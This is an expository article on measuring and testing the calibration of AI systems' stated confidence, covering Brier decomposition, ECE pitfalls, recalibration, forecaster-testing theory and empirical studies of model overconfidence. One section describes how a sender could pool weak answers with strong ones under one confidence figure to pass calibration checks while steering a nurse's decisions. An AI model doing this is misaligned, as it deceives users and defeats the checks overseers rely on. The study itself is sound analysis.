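| B | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.09 | +30 |
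| C | 0.295 | 0.81 | 0.279 | 0.129 | 0.09 | −60 |

The calibration term and resolution come from splitting up the Brier score. Let wₖ be the share of answers given confidence pₖ, let qₖ be the share of those that are right, and let ȳ be the share right overall. Within one group the expected squared error is

qₖ(pₖ − 1)² + (1 − qₖ)pₖ² = (pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ).

The first part is the penalty for stating the wrong figure, and the second is the variance left inside the group. Averaged over all groups, that variance equals the overall variance ȳ(1 − ȳ) minus the variance between groups, so

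Brier = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ).

These are the calibration term, resolution and base-rate uncertainty. Base-rate uncertainty depends only on how often the sender is right, and is 0.24 for all three senders. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) includes a short proof that resolution is the variance of the reports after each stated figure is replaced with the true frequency. After that replacement, A's reports are all still 60%, so their variance is zero, while B and C each have some reports of 90% and some of 30%.

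According to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a forecast is useful if its resolution exceeds its calibration term. Otherwise, its Brier score is no better than the score from always forecasting the overall average. C fails this test because its resolution is 0.09 and its calibration term is 0.129, so a receiver who takes C's forecasts literally would be better off with A.

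### What each measure misses

Expected calibration error (ECE) does not distinguish A from B. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) cautions that ECE can also be low just because the questions were easy. A sender that is right 97 times in 100 and always says "99%" has an ECE of 0.02, even though it gives the three wrong answers the same confidence as the right ones.

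ECE also doesn't show whether a system claims too much or too little confidence, which is why *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports overconfidence alongside it. But errors in opposite directions cancel out in the overconfidence measure. Suppose a system gives 90% confidence for half of its answers and gets 60% of them right, and gives 60% confidence for the other half and gets 90% of them right. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 75%, so its overconfidence is zero, but its ECE is 0.3.

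Errors can cancel inside a bin too. Suppose a sender says "81%" on 50 answers and gets 45 right, then says "89%" on another 50 and gets 40 right. With ten bins of equal width, all 100 answers fall between 80% and 90%. Mean confidence and accuracy in that bin are both 85%, so the ECE is 0. With twenty bins, the two groups fall into different bins and the ECE is 0.09.

Narrower bins hold fewer answers, so chance alone can create a gap between stated confidence and accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model that says "50%" on 20 answers will show an average gap of about 9 percentage points. With 2,000 answers, the gap shrinks to less than 1 point. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that the usual estimate of calibration error is therefore above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. Some researchers use bins with equal numbers of answers, but language models tend to repeat the same few figures. Dai and Wang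 (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of the confidence reports from each of six models, so equal-sized bins would have to split answers with identical confidence. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can reliably recover the true error from a finite record without further assumptions.

The choice of bins matters most when the differences in ECE are small. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that the average ECE of Meta's LLaMA-3 in languages other than English stayed between 22.8% and 23.3% as the number of bins rose from 10 to 25. No choice of bins would make that model look calibrated, but an ECE of 3% is not clearly better than one of 4% unless the bins are the same and the record is long.

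Brier scores are hard to compare across sets of questions, because base-rate uncertainty changes with accuracy. A sender that gives every answer 44% confidence and is right on 2 in 100 has an ECE of 0.42, but its Brier score of about 0.20 is better than that of the perfectly calibrated A. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, LLaMA-3's answers in Chinese similarly had the worst ECE of any language but almost the best Brier score outside English.

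Resolution measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, regardless of which group gets the higher probabilities. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a forecaster who says "0%" whenever the event will happen and "100%" whenever it won't. This forecaster has the highest possible resolution and also the highest possible calibration error. Anyone who takes the forecasts at face value will always be wrong, but someone who understands the pattern can reverse them and always be right.

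AUROC does not measure how high a system's confidence is, so B and C get the same score even though the nurse gains 30 with one and loses 60 with the other. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration for systems in use. That is right for someone who must take each confidence figure at face value, but less so for someone who has seen the system's record.

### Correcting a sender's reports from its record

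The nurse does worse with C than with the other senders, but C separates right answers from wrong ones as well as B does. If she has C's record, she can see that it was right 90% of the time when it said "99%" and 30% of the time when it said "80%", and she can adjust for this. She will then act on the same 50 answers as she would with B and gain the same 30. She can't improve her results with A this way, because A gives every answer the same figure. That figure is already correct, and changing it would not show her which answers are more likely to be right.

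*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) describes this kind of correction. If it rains on 20% of the days when a forecaster says "30%", the audience might do best to read "30%" as 20%. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) shows that replacing each figure with the true frequency removes the calibration term from the Brier score and leaves resolution unchanged. C's score would therefore fall from 0.279 to 0.15, the same as B's.

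The true frequencies are known only afterwards, but Foster and Hart prove that a receiver can do equally well in the long run while the answers are still coming in. Each time the sender states a figure, she replaces it with the share of its earlier answers at that figure that were right. This works for any sequence of questions, even one chosen by an adversary, but she needs enough answers. After ten answers marked "99%", there is a 7% chance that C has got seven or fewer right, which would wrongly lead her to stop relying on the good half. After 50, the chance of such a misleading record is about one in a thousand.

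The nurse doesn't need this bookkeeping if the sender is calibrated. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) compare the payoff of a receiver who takes every report at face value with the most she could have earned by choosing one fixed action for each reported figure. They call the difference her regret and prove that it equals the sender's calibration error, measured in her payoffs. The nurse's regret is 90 with C, since she lost 60 and could have gained 30. With a calibrated sender, regret is zero for every receiver, whatever her stakes. But the comparison takes the sender's sorting of cases as given, so regret is also zero with A.

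Rescaling applies an old record to new questions, so it may fail when the questions change. Suppose C's "99%" answers were right 45 times in 50 on adult doses, which earned the nurse 30. Her ward then starts asking about newborns, where those answers are right only 60% of the time. The running average in her notebook would stay above 75% for about another 50 answers. She would lose 0.6 per answer on average, which would wipe out the 30 she had gained. Foster and Hart's theorem still holds, because it compares her with the best single reading of "99%" over the whole period, and no single reading suits both kinds of question. If she counted only recent answers, she would notice the change sooner, but chance would mislead her more often.

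Michael and colleagues' results give some reason to expect this problem. The models they tested were overconfident on hard tests, such as logic puzzles, and underconfident on easy ones, such as science trivia. The simplest explanation, which psychologists also give for the same pattern in people, is that confidence follows difficulty only loosely, so it drops less than accuracy does as questions get harder. Michael and colleagues did not test any corrections, but one fitted to the easy tests would raise a model's stated confidence, which would worsen its overconfidence on the hard tests.

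### Calibration within groups

A record can also mislead a receiver when nothing changes over time. Suppose a sender assigns 80% confidence to its answers to 50 general questions and 50 medical questions, and gets 48 of the general questions and 32 of the medical ones right. Overall, 80 of its 100 answers are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. But a nurse who asks only the medical questions will act on every answer and lose an average of 0.44 per answer.

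What she needs is a stronger condition, which computer scientists call multicalibration. It requires

P(right | stated confidence c, group g) = c

for every group on a chosen list, and the groups may overlap. To get closer to it, one looks for the combination of group and stated figure where the gap does most damage, replaces the figure there with the true frequency, and repeats until all the gaps are small. The method is the same rescaling as before, carried out group by group.

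The right list of groups is not always obvious. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) studied a separate predictor that estimates how likely an answer from the model Qwen3-8B is to be right, which they had already corrected topic by topic. On computer-security questions where the predictor estimated a 70–80% chance of a right answer, its mean estimate was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were right, which looks like good calibration. But only 50.0% were right when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% when it had not. A receiver with the 0.75 threshold would roughly break even by acting on all of these answers, and would gain 0.62 per answer by acting only when the reasoning had not considered several plausible answers.

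No list of groups can cover every kind of question. If every question were its own group, a system would have to know the exact probability that each answer is right to be calibrated. Small groups also supply little data, and the definition that Fedorova and colleagues use tolerates larger errors in rarer groups. People who write in a less common language may therefore get the weakest assurance, and calibration is already worse for them. The two models in *Beyond the Final Layer* were much less well calibrated in other languages than in English, at every number of bins.

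The wording of a question can also matter. Calibration compares averages over many cases, so a well-calibrated model can still give inconsistent answers about a single case. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked models for the probability that a label applied and, separately, for the probability that it did not. The two should add up to 100%. When one language model stated its probabilities in words, their sum missed 100% by an average of 12 percentage points. A nurse might therefore get conflicting answers by asking whether a dose is safe and then whether it is unsafe.

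### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

The example of Sender A shows that calibration alone requires only knowing one's own average. Dawid gives a similar example, in which a forecaster who has seen r wet days in n puts the chance of rain on the next day at (r + 1)/(n + 2). He will be calibrated in the long run whenever the share of wet days approaches a fixed value. But if wet days come in clusters, a tester who looks only at the days that follow a wet one will find that it rains more often than he forecast.

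Dawid's full criterion allows for checks of this kind. The tester may pick days by any rule that uses only what the forecaster knew beforehand, and on those days the average forecast must match the share of wet days in the long run. A coherent forecaster is one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability. Dawid proved that if such a forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast, he must be certain of passing every such check. Dawid saw this as a problem for the theory of coherence, since the forecaster could never conclude from a bad record that he was miscalibrated, and real forecasters often are. A receiver therefore can't treat a sender's certainty about its own calibration as evidence that the sender is calibrated.

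Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, proved that any two sequences of forecasts that meet his criterion must agree in the long run, given the same information, so meeting it would be a real achievement. But the ordinary test sorts days only by the forecast, and a forecaster can pass it without knowing anything about the weather. Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), treat forecasting as a game against Nature and prove that a forecaster who randomises can become calibrated whatever the outcomes. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper because the result "cannot be true".

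The forecaster has to randomise because Nature could otherwise predict the forecast. As *Que-sais je?* (2017) points out, Nature could then send rain whenever the forecast was 50% or less and sunshine whenever it was higher, so every forecast would be badly wrong.

Hart's proof starts with an easier problem, in which the forecaster knows the strategy of the "rainmaker" who decides the weather, including any randomization in it. Each day he could announce the true chance of rain, rounded to the nearest of N evenly spaced values. With N = 10, these are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, and rounding puts him off by at most 5 percentage points. Random variation adds an expected error of at most ½√(N/T) after T days, which is another 5 points when T is 1,000. The expected value of his ECE, with one bin for each announced value, is therefore at most 10 points.

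So for each of the rainmaker's strategies there is a good reply. This alone doesn't guarantee that one reply is good against all of them, but the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, does so for finite games where players may randomise. Some single randomised strategy must therefore keep the expected error within 10 points whatever the weather. In general, N³ days are enough for an error of 1/N, so a million days are enough for an error of 1 point. Hart's argument shows only that such a strategy exists, but other proofs construct one.

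Stricter checks do not necessarily help. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* extends the result to any countable list of calibration tests, including every test a computer could run. A forecaster who knows the list can pass every test on it, though this may require a method that no computer could run.

This forecaster knows nothing about the weather in advance, but he sees each day's weather before making his next forecast. A language model usually gets no feedback on whether its last answer was right, so it is unlikely to have achieved a calibrated record this way. A's method is a more realistic worry, because a sender that has learned its average accuracy can keep quoting it without further feedback.

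A calibrated sender may not be honest, either. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) examines an informed expert who wants to influence a decision-maker and has to pass a calibration test. The expert can pass while hiding some of what he knows, by giving the same figure for cases he knows have different probabilities, as long as that figure is their true average. Suppose B were designed to make the nurse act as often as possible. It could combine about 17 of its weak answers with its 50 strong ones and say "75%" for all 67, since three quarters of them would be right. Its calibration record would be perfect, but the nurse would act on 67 answers instead of 50, and her gain would fall from 30 to 0.

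### Telling an expert from a quack

Foster and Hart conclude that experts should be tested by the Brier score, because anyone can achieve calibration but good sorting takes knowledge. B's mixing raises the score from 0.15 to 0.195, so this test would expose it. But the score alone cannot show whether a sender is ignorant or is facing unpredictable questions. If rain has a 50% chance each day, regardless of earlier weather, nobody can score below 0.25 in the long run.

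Comparing two senders on the same questions avoids this difficulty. According to decades of theory summarized in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026), a tester generally cannot tell a lone expert from someone uninformed, but can identify the better informed of two people. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes two ways to do it. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein compare how probable each expert's forecasts made the actual outcomes. If one expert knows the true process and the other doesn't, either the test identifies the informed one or their forecasts were nearly the same. On the 100 answers in the example, the record is about 800 million times as probable under B's figures as under A's.

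The other method is Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart's cross-calibration test, which checks each expert's calibration separately for each combination of the experts' forecasts. Suppose expert A says "60%" for two groups of answers, while expert B says "90%" for the first group and "30%" for the second. If 90% of the first group and 30% of the second are right, B is calibrated in both groups and A in neither. An expert who forecasts according to the true process is certain to pass, whatever the others do.

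Another way to test a single forecaster is to require a complete theory in advance, with a probability for every possible history, as Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) do in *A Nonmanipulable Test*. The true theory passes with probability one. An ignorant forecaster who picks a theory at random, by whatever method, will fail on a large set of possible histories. But "large" is meant in the topological sense, which implies little about the probability of failure. Olszewski and Sandroni acknowledge that, for any finite list of processes that might be generating the data, an ignorant forecaster can choose a method that passes with probability one under each of them.

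In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) use a contract instead of a test, and define expertise as the ability to find things out. Someone who claims to be an expert receives a payment, names the outcome they think least likely, and pays a penalty if it happens. The contract can sometimes keep charlatans out if experts can learn something new before they answer. Otherwise, every charlatan would accept any contract that all experts would accept.

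In one of their examples, one of two outcomes has a 3/4 chance, but nobody knows which. An expert can run a pilot study that identifies the more likely outcome three times in four. Someone with no idea which outcome is more likely pays the penalty half the time without the study and 3/8 of the time with it. Suppose the payment is 7.5, the penalty is 16 and the study costs 1. An undecided expert expects 7.5 − 6 − 1 = 0.5 and accepts. An undecided charlatan, who can't run the study, expects 7.5 − 8 = −0.5 and declines.

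However, a charlatan who feels sure which outcome is more likely will expect to pay the penalty only a quarter of the time, and will therefore accept the contract. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract that all experts would accept can deter every charlatan. Such a contract deters only the charlatans who know how little they know, so it relies on the self-assessment of the people it is meant to screen.

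In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026), a judge hears two speakers and wants to pick the expert. The expert knows the true state, a point on a scale from −1 to 1, while the other speaker is a quack who knows nothing. Both want to be chosen. The judge has her own signal of the state, which is off by at most a known amount, so she can rule out any claim too far from it. In the best equilibrium for her, the expert tells the truth and the quack picks a point at random, with the same overall spread as the expert's claims. If both claims fit her signal, she chooses the one nearer the end of the scale. If she didn't favor claims near the ends, the quack would do better by staying near the middle, where a false claim is more likely to fit.

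How often she picks the expert depends on how much she knows. If her signal is off by at most 5% of the scale in either direction, she fails to rule out the quack's claim only about one time in ten, and she picks the expert 95% of the time. If it can be off by half the scale, she picks the expert two times in three. Hörner and Onuchic apply the model to people who rate chatbots by comparing two answers to the same question. One system has the relevant information, and the other gives an answer that is only plausible. In their model, the comparison keeps the informed system truthful, but a rater who knows little about the subject will still often reward the other system.

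## How closely stated confidence follows errors in answers

Researchers usually test a model's self-assessment by giving it questions with known answers and asking for a confidence figure with each reply. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) summarizes the early work. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained only on large amounts of text computed probabilities for their answers that matched their accuracy fairly well. Later training on human ratings, which turns such models into helpful assistants, weakened the match. In 2023, Tian and colleagues asked assistants how sure they were and found that, on factual questions, the stated figures were a better guide to accuracy than the computed probabilities. Xiong and colleagues compared different ways of asking in the same year. Some helped a little, but the models remained overconfident.

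### Eleven models on six tests

Michael and colleagues ran a broader, preregistered test, committing to a set of analyses in advance. They gave six sets of questions to 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of these models now have successors. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

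The table averages the results of the 11 models on each test.

| Test | Task | Share right | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT-EN | questions about a reading passage | 94% | 82% |
| SciQ | science trivia | 96% | 91% |
| LifeEval | guessing ages at death | 53% | 61% |
| BoolQ | true-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% |
| HaluEval | judging a supplied answer | 52% | 69% |
| LSAT-AR | logic puzzles | 59% | 84% |

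The overall gap between confidence and accuracy depends on the mix of questions. If each test had equal weight, mean confidence would be 80% and accuracy 73%. A set of only reading passages would have shown underconfidence.

The averages for the logic puzzles also combine two different groups. Four models got 95% to 97% of the puzzles right, and the other seven got 29% to 45%. Those seven stated between 64% and 90% confidence on average, while o3, which was right 97% of the time, stated only 82%. Only 86 of the 230 puzzles had usable answers from every model, so chance alone could shift an accuracy figure by up to about 10 percentage points. That is far too little to explain the gap between GPT-4o's 86% confidence and its 36% accuracy.

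### Varying difficulty with life tables

These tests differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so any of the three could explain why overconfidence varies. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same. A typical question is about an American man who has lived at least 25 years. The model guesses his age at death and states how certain it is that the guess is within five years of the truth. The person's sex, the age already reached and the margin (1, 5, 10 or 20 years) vary between questions.

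The researchers score each guess by its true probability of falling within the margin, which they calculate from the US Social Security Administration's life tables. For a guess g and a margin r, it is

Σ S(i) · q(i), for every age i from g − r to g + r,

where S(i) is the chance that a person of that sex who has reached the stated age will live to age i, and q(i) is the chance of then dying at that age. A guess of 78 with a margin of five years adds up the chances for ages 73 to 83. The best possible guess sets a ceiling on the score, and the difficulty of a question is 1 minus that ceiling. Because the true probability is known, a single confidence report can be checked without collecting many answers at the same figure.

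With a one-year margin, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but their guesses had only a 9.6% chance of being right. With a 20-year margin, they stated 80.5%, and the true figure was 92.0%. Neither error would mislead a nurse who acts only on confidence above 75%, because in each case the stated and true figures are on the same side of that threshold. A receiver who gains 3 from a right action and loses 1 from a wrong one gains on average by acting when the chance of being right is above 25%. She would act on the stated 34.2% and lose an average of 0.62 per guess.

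The average ceiling was 56.8%, and ten of the 11 models scored between 53% and 55%. Those ten were about equally good at guessing ages, so their calibration differed almost entirely because of how they judged their guesses. Claude Haiku 3 scored 53.0% and stated 79.8% confidence, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53.8% and stated 53.4%.

Five of the models were reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Their average ECE on LifeEval was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. Their stated confidence correlated with the true probability at 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the chat models. Michael and colleagues also measured how quickly overconfidence grew with difficulty. For a model that guesses near the ceiling, a slope of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as accuracy when questions get harder, and a slope of 1 means that it doesn't fall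 at all. The average slope was 0.17 for reasoning models and 0.73 for chat models. Claude Haiku 3's was 0.996, so it was about as confident of being within one year as of being within 20.

Some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from having memorised the life tables. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to look for specific table values in the models' written reasoning. It found strong evidence of them in about 71% of replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 and in half of those from o3, but in none from GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 3. Memorisation is less likely to explain Claude Sonnet 3.7's calibration, since only one of its 751 replies showed strong evidence of table values. On the 692 replies with no sign of the tables, its ECE was 0.037. GPT-4o, the best calibrated of the chat models, had an ECE of 0.084 on 706 such replies.

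LifeEval is also unusual because most of the uncertainty is about how long people live. A model that has accurate information about how widely lifespans vary can state a good probability without any information about its own weaknesses. The other tests require a model to detect its own mistakes, and the reasoning models did less consistently well on them. Claude Sonnet 4 had an ECE of 0.06 on LifeEval but 0.33 on the logic puzzles. In HaluEval, the researchers showed each model an answer, told it that the answer was its own, and asked how likely it was to be right. About half of the answers were deliberately false. Claude Sonnet 4's confidence averaged 96% across all the answers, and its ECE of 0.45 was the worst of the 11 models.

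### Why confidence lags behind difficulty

The hard-easy effect is overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described it in people in 1977. One view is that the effect is a statistical artefact of regression to the mean, in which case it would appear even in a person or AI system that makes the best possible use of what it knows.

Suppose a sender's chance of being right varies from question to question, with an average of m. On each question it has only a rough impression of its chance, p. Its best estimate lies somewhere between that impression and the average, because an unusually high or low impression is partly due to error. On questions where the true chance is p, its average stated confidence is then

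c = m + k(p − m),

where k is between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the impressions are rougher. Overconfidence on these questions is

c − p = (1 − k)(m − p),

which is positive when p is below average and negative when it is above. If m is 0.7 and k is 0.5, the sender states 55% on average where its true chance is 40%, and 80% where its true chance is 90%.

This sender can still be perfectly calibrated, because the questions it answers with 80% confidence include some hard ones that looked easy and some easy ones that looked hard. The hard-easy effect appears when a researcher sorts the answers by a difficulty the sender could not see clearly. A receiver sees only the stated confidence, so she would lose nothing by trusting it.

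LifeEval's results don't fully fit this explanation. Each question states the margin, so a model can take into account that landing within one year is harder than landing within 20. In addition, ECE groups answers by stated confidence, so it should be close to zero if regression were the only cause, but it averaged 0.150 for chat models. However, that second argument assumes that the model's estimates lean towards the right average. If they lean towards one that suits easier questions, the model will be overconfident on a hard test even if it handles its impressions sensibly. Michael and colleagues attribute part of the overall overconfidence to the difficulty of the questions they chose, and suggest that models may also lack relevant knowledge without recognising it.

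### Weaker and stronger models

If weaker models are worse at judging their own answers, self-assessment fails where users need it most. In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, Ghosh and Panday (2026) asked four models 6,000 questions each and concluded that the worst performer was also the most overconfident. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 had a stated confidence of 95.7% but got 23.3% of the questions right, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had a stated confidence of 99.5% and got 80.9% right.

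This is weak evidence that Kimi K2 had less insight. Both models claimed near certainty almost regardless of the question, so the less accurate one was bound to be more overconfident. Kimi K2's accuracy is also suspicious, because it was right on only 6.6% of the questions in HellaSwag, a four-option multiple-choice test where random guessing would get 25%. The scoring program may have misread its answers. Among the other three models, the more accurate ones were not always better calibrated. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro but had a lower ECE (0.122 compared with 0.185).

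The evidence is clearer for very small models. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five open models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with up to ten options per question, the models were right 16% to 29% of the time, and their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Their confidence was still far too high when the researchers asked for a percentage instead of a decimal.

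ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 larger commercial models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Within each generation, the larger model had the better Brier score, but newer models did not always beat older ones. The recent Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367. Five of the models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for picking one of the four options at random and always stating 25% confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

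The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so the equal scores don't mean that the volunteer and the models were equally good at judging themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence in every answer. Its confidence reports improved on this by 0.040. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 the same way, but improved on this by 0.103. By this measure, the volunteer was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although one person is a very small sample.

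A quarter of the questions were about things that a person could know only by having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The stronger models usually gave 25% confidence on these, so they seemed to be guessing, but they were right considerably more often than that. This underconfidence would rarely lead a user into a bad decision, but she would miss some useful answers.

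### Asking in another language

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven open models on the same exam questions in English and in 16 African languages. The models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial systems. The AUROC of their stated confidence was 0.71 in English but 0.54 in the African languages, barely better than chance.

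The models were also only about half as accurate in the African languages as in English, and confidence may be a worse guide to hard questions in any language. To test this, Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that English accuracy fell to the African level. The gap in AUROC then shrank from 0.17 to 0.03, small enough to be due to chance. Most of the gap remained when Grimbly instead compared questions of equal difficulty in English, but the models were still less accurate in the African languages. That comparison therefore can't show whether the models judge themselves worse in those languages or just find the questions harder.

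Suppose a clinic uses one of these models in Wolof and wants its error rate to be no higher than it is in English. The clinic could let the model answer only the questions it is most confident about and pass the rest to a person. Grimbly found that under this rule the models could answer only 7.6% of the questions in African languages, even when the answers were ranked by the models' internal probabilities, which worked better than their stated confidence. With a perfect ranking of the same answers, they could have answered 51%.

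Rescaling the confidence figures would not help the clinic, because it doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence. In the African languages, rescaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence to 0.04, but AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, stayed near chance.

### Asking in other words

A model's stated confidence also depends on how the request for it is worded. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, had Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash answer 99 trivia questions, then asked several times how confident they were in those answers. One version asked for the chance that the answer was right, and another for the chance that it was wrong. The models' confidence changed by an average of 4 to 8 percentage points from the original request.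 Between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold, so someone using that threshold to decide whether to accept an answer would have made the opposite decision about them.

Calibration also depended on when Meyer and colleagues asked for a model's confidence. DeepSeek Flash was well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.029, when it gave its confidence together with the answer. When they asked in a separate request afterwards, its confidence averaged 78%, although 91% of its answers were right. Claude Sonnet 5 changed less. These figures are imprecise because each model made fewer than ten errors.

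Meyer and colleagues checked every apparent error by hand and found that some of the answers were right and the answer key was wrong or incomplete. For example, the key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, who won eight. These corrections raised measured accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points. An error in the key makes a confident right answer look like overconfidence. This matters more as models improve, because errors in the key then make up a larger share of the apparent mistakes.

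Some changes of wording stop a model from giving a usable confidence figure. When Karmakar and Chatterjee paraphrased the instructions for a task, the small model Mistral-7B gave a readable figure in 0.2% of its replies on one test. With other wordings, it did so in 29% to 100% of replies, depending on the test. An average that skips unreadable replies can therefore hide a large part of a model's behaviour.

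### Confidence during a debate

When a user challenges an answer, the model's confidence should respond to the arguments. Prasad and Nguyen tested this with 60 debates between ten models from 2024 and early 2025, all of which now have successors. In each debate, two models argued opposite sides of a policy question over three rounds. After each round, each model privately stated its chance of winning.

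Debates can test confidence without an answer key. Only one side can win, so the two sides' chances must add up to 100% and average 50%, however unequal the debaters are. An argument that improves one side's chances must hurt the other's by the same amount, so average confidence should stay at 50% throughout. Instead, it started at 72.9% and rose to 83.3%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished at least 75% confident that they would win.

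Models were less overconfident when they debated copies of themselves and knew that their opponents were equally capable, but their average confidence still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When Prasad and Nguyen told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, they began at 50.0% and ended at 57.1%. People are similarly overconfident at the start, with college debaters averaging 65% in an earlier study.

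The result may not carry over fully to factual questions. The models were arguing for an assigned side, which could have biased their judgement, and they were predicting a verdict on their performance. Still, the result suggests that a model's rising confidence over a long argument is poor evidence that its position has become stronger.

### The newest models

Stated confidence from some newer models follows accuracy much more closely, at least on routine tasks. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested 19 language models on labelling texts for social scientists. The median expected calibration error (ECE) across tasks was 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Claude Sonnet 5. Jev, a specialised model that returns a probability for each label, scored 0.157, and the other 16 language models did worse than that.

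*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found a larger error in the stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one condition, the model gave 123 answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. Its mean confidence in them was 98.5%, but 82.9% were right. A nurse with the 75% threshold would still gain by acting on these answers. Someone with a 90% threshold would lose an average of 0.71 per answer, counting each success as a gain of 1 and each mistake as a loss of 9. GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all of its answers in this top range, so its stated confidence did little to show which ones to check. Claude Fable 5 spread its answers over more of the scale.

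The error can be far larger on research problems. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra predicted it would settle 61.7% of a set of open mathematical conjectures but settled 10.3%. These tests use such different questions that their results can't be combined to rank companies or show how fast calibration is improving.

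### Guessing and abstaining

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual knowledge, includes models released as recently as November 2026. It doesn't ask for a confidence figure. A model can answer a question or decline, and the benchmark reports what it calls a hallucination rate:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate on the board, 4% at certain settings. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.2, answered 79% of all questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67. It must therefore have been wrong on about 12% of the questions, which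 implies a hallucination rate of about 57%, though rounding could move this by several points.

A high error rate does not show that a model is badly calibrated. Suppose a model faces 100 questions and knows exactly how likely it is to answer each one correctly. The chance is 95% for 60 of them, 60% for 20 and 10% for the other 20. The model's error rate depends on how sure it has to be before it answers.

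| Answers when its confidence is | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 75% | 57 | 3 | 40 | 7% | 54 |
| at least 50% | 69 | 11 | 20 | 35% | 58 |
| any level | 71 | 29 | 0 | 100% | 42 |

The model's knowledge and self-assessment are the same in every row, and only its willingness to abstain changes. Each wrong answer cancels one right answer in the net score, so the model maximizes that score by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. A developer who wanted the lowest hallucination rate would make the model much more cautious, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

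Very small models can therefore do well on this measure. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest rate, 1%. A refusal counts the same whether the model would have been right or wrong, so the rate can't show how much useful knowledge such a model withholds.

The share of given answers that are right matters more to someone who cannot check them. For Claude Fable 5.2, that share is 79 out of about 91, or 87%. If a nurse with the 75% threshold asked questions like those in the benchmark, she would gain 0.47 per answer by acting on every answer, even though the model usually guesses when it doesn't know.

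A change in the hallucination rate can still be evidence about self-knowledge when accuracy is also known. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without any loss of accuracy. If GPT-6 Astra had begun to decline questions at random, it would also have withheld many right answers. It probably declined mostly the questions it would have got wrong, which requires some ability to recognize them. But GPT-6 Astra may also know more, which could have made up for right answers it withheld.

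## Judging competence before and during a task

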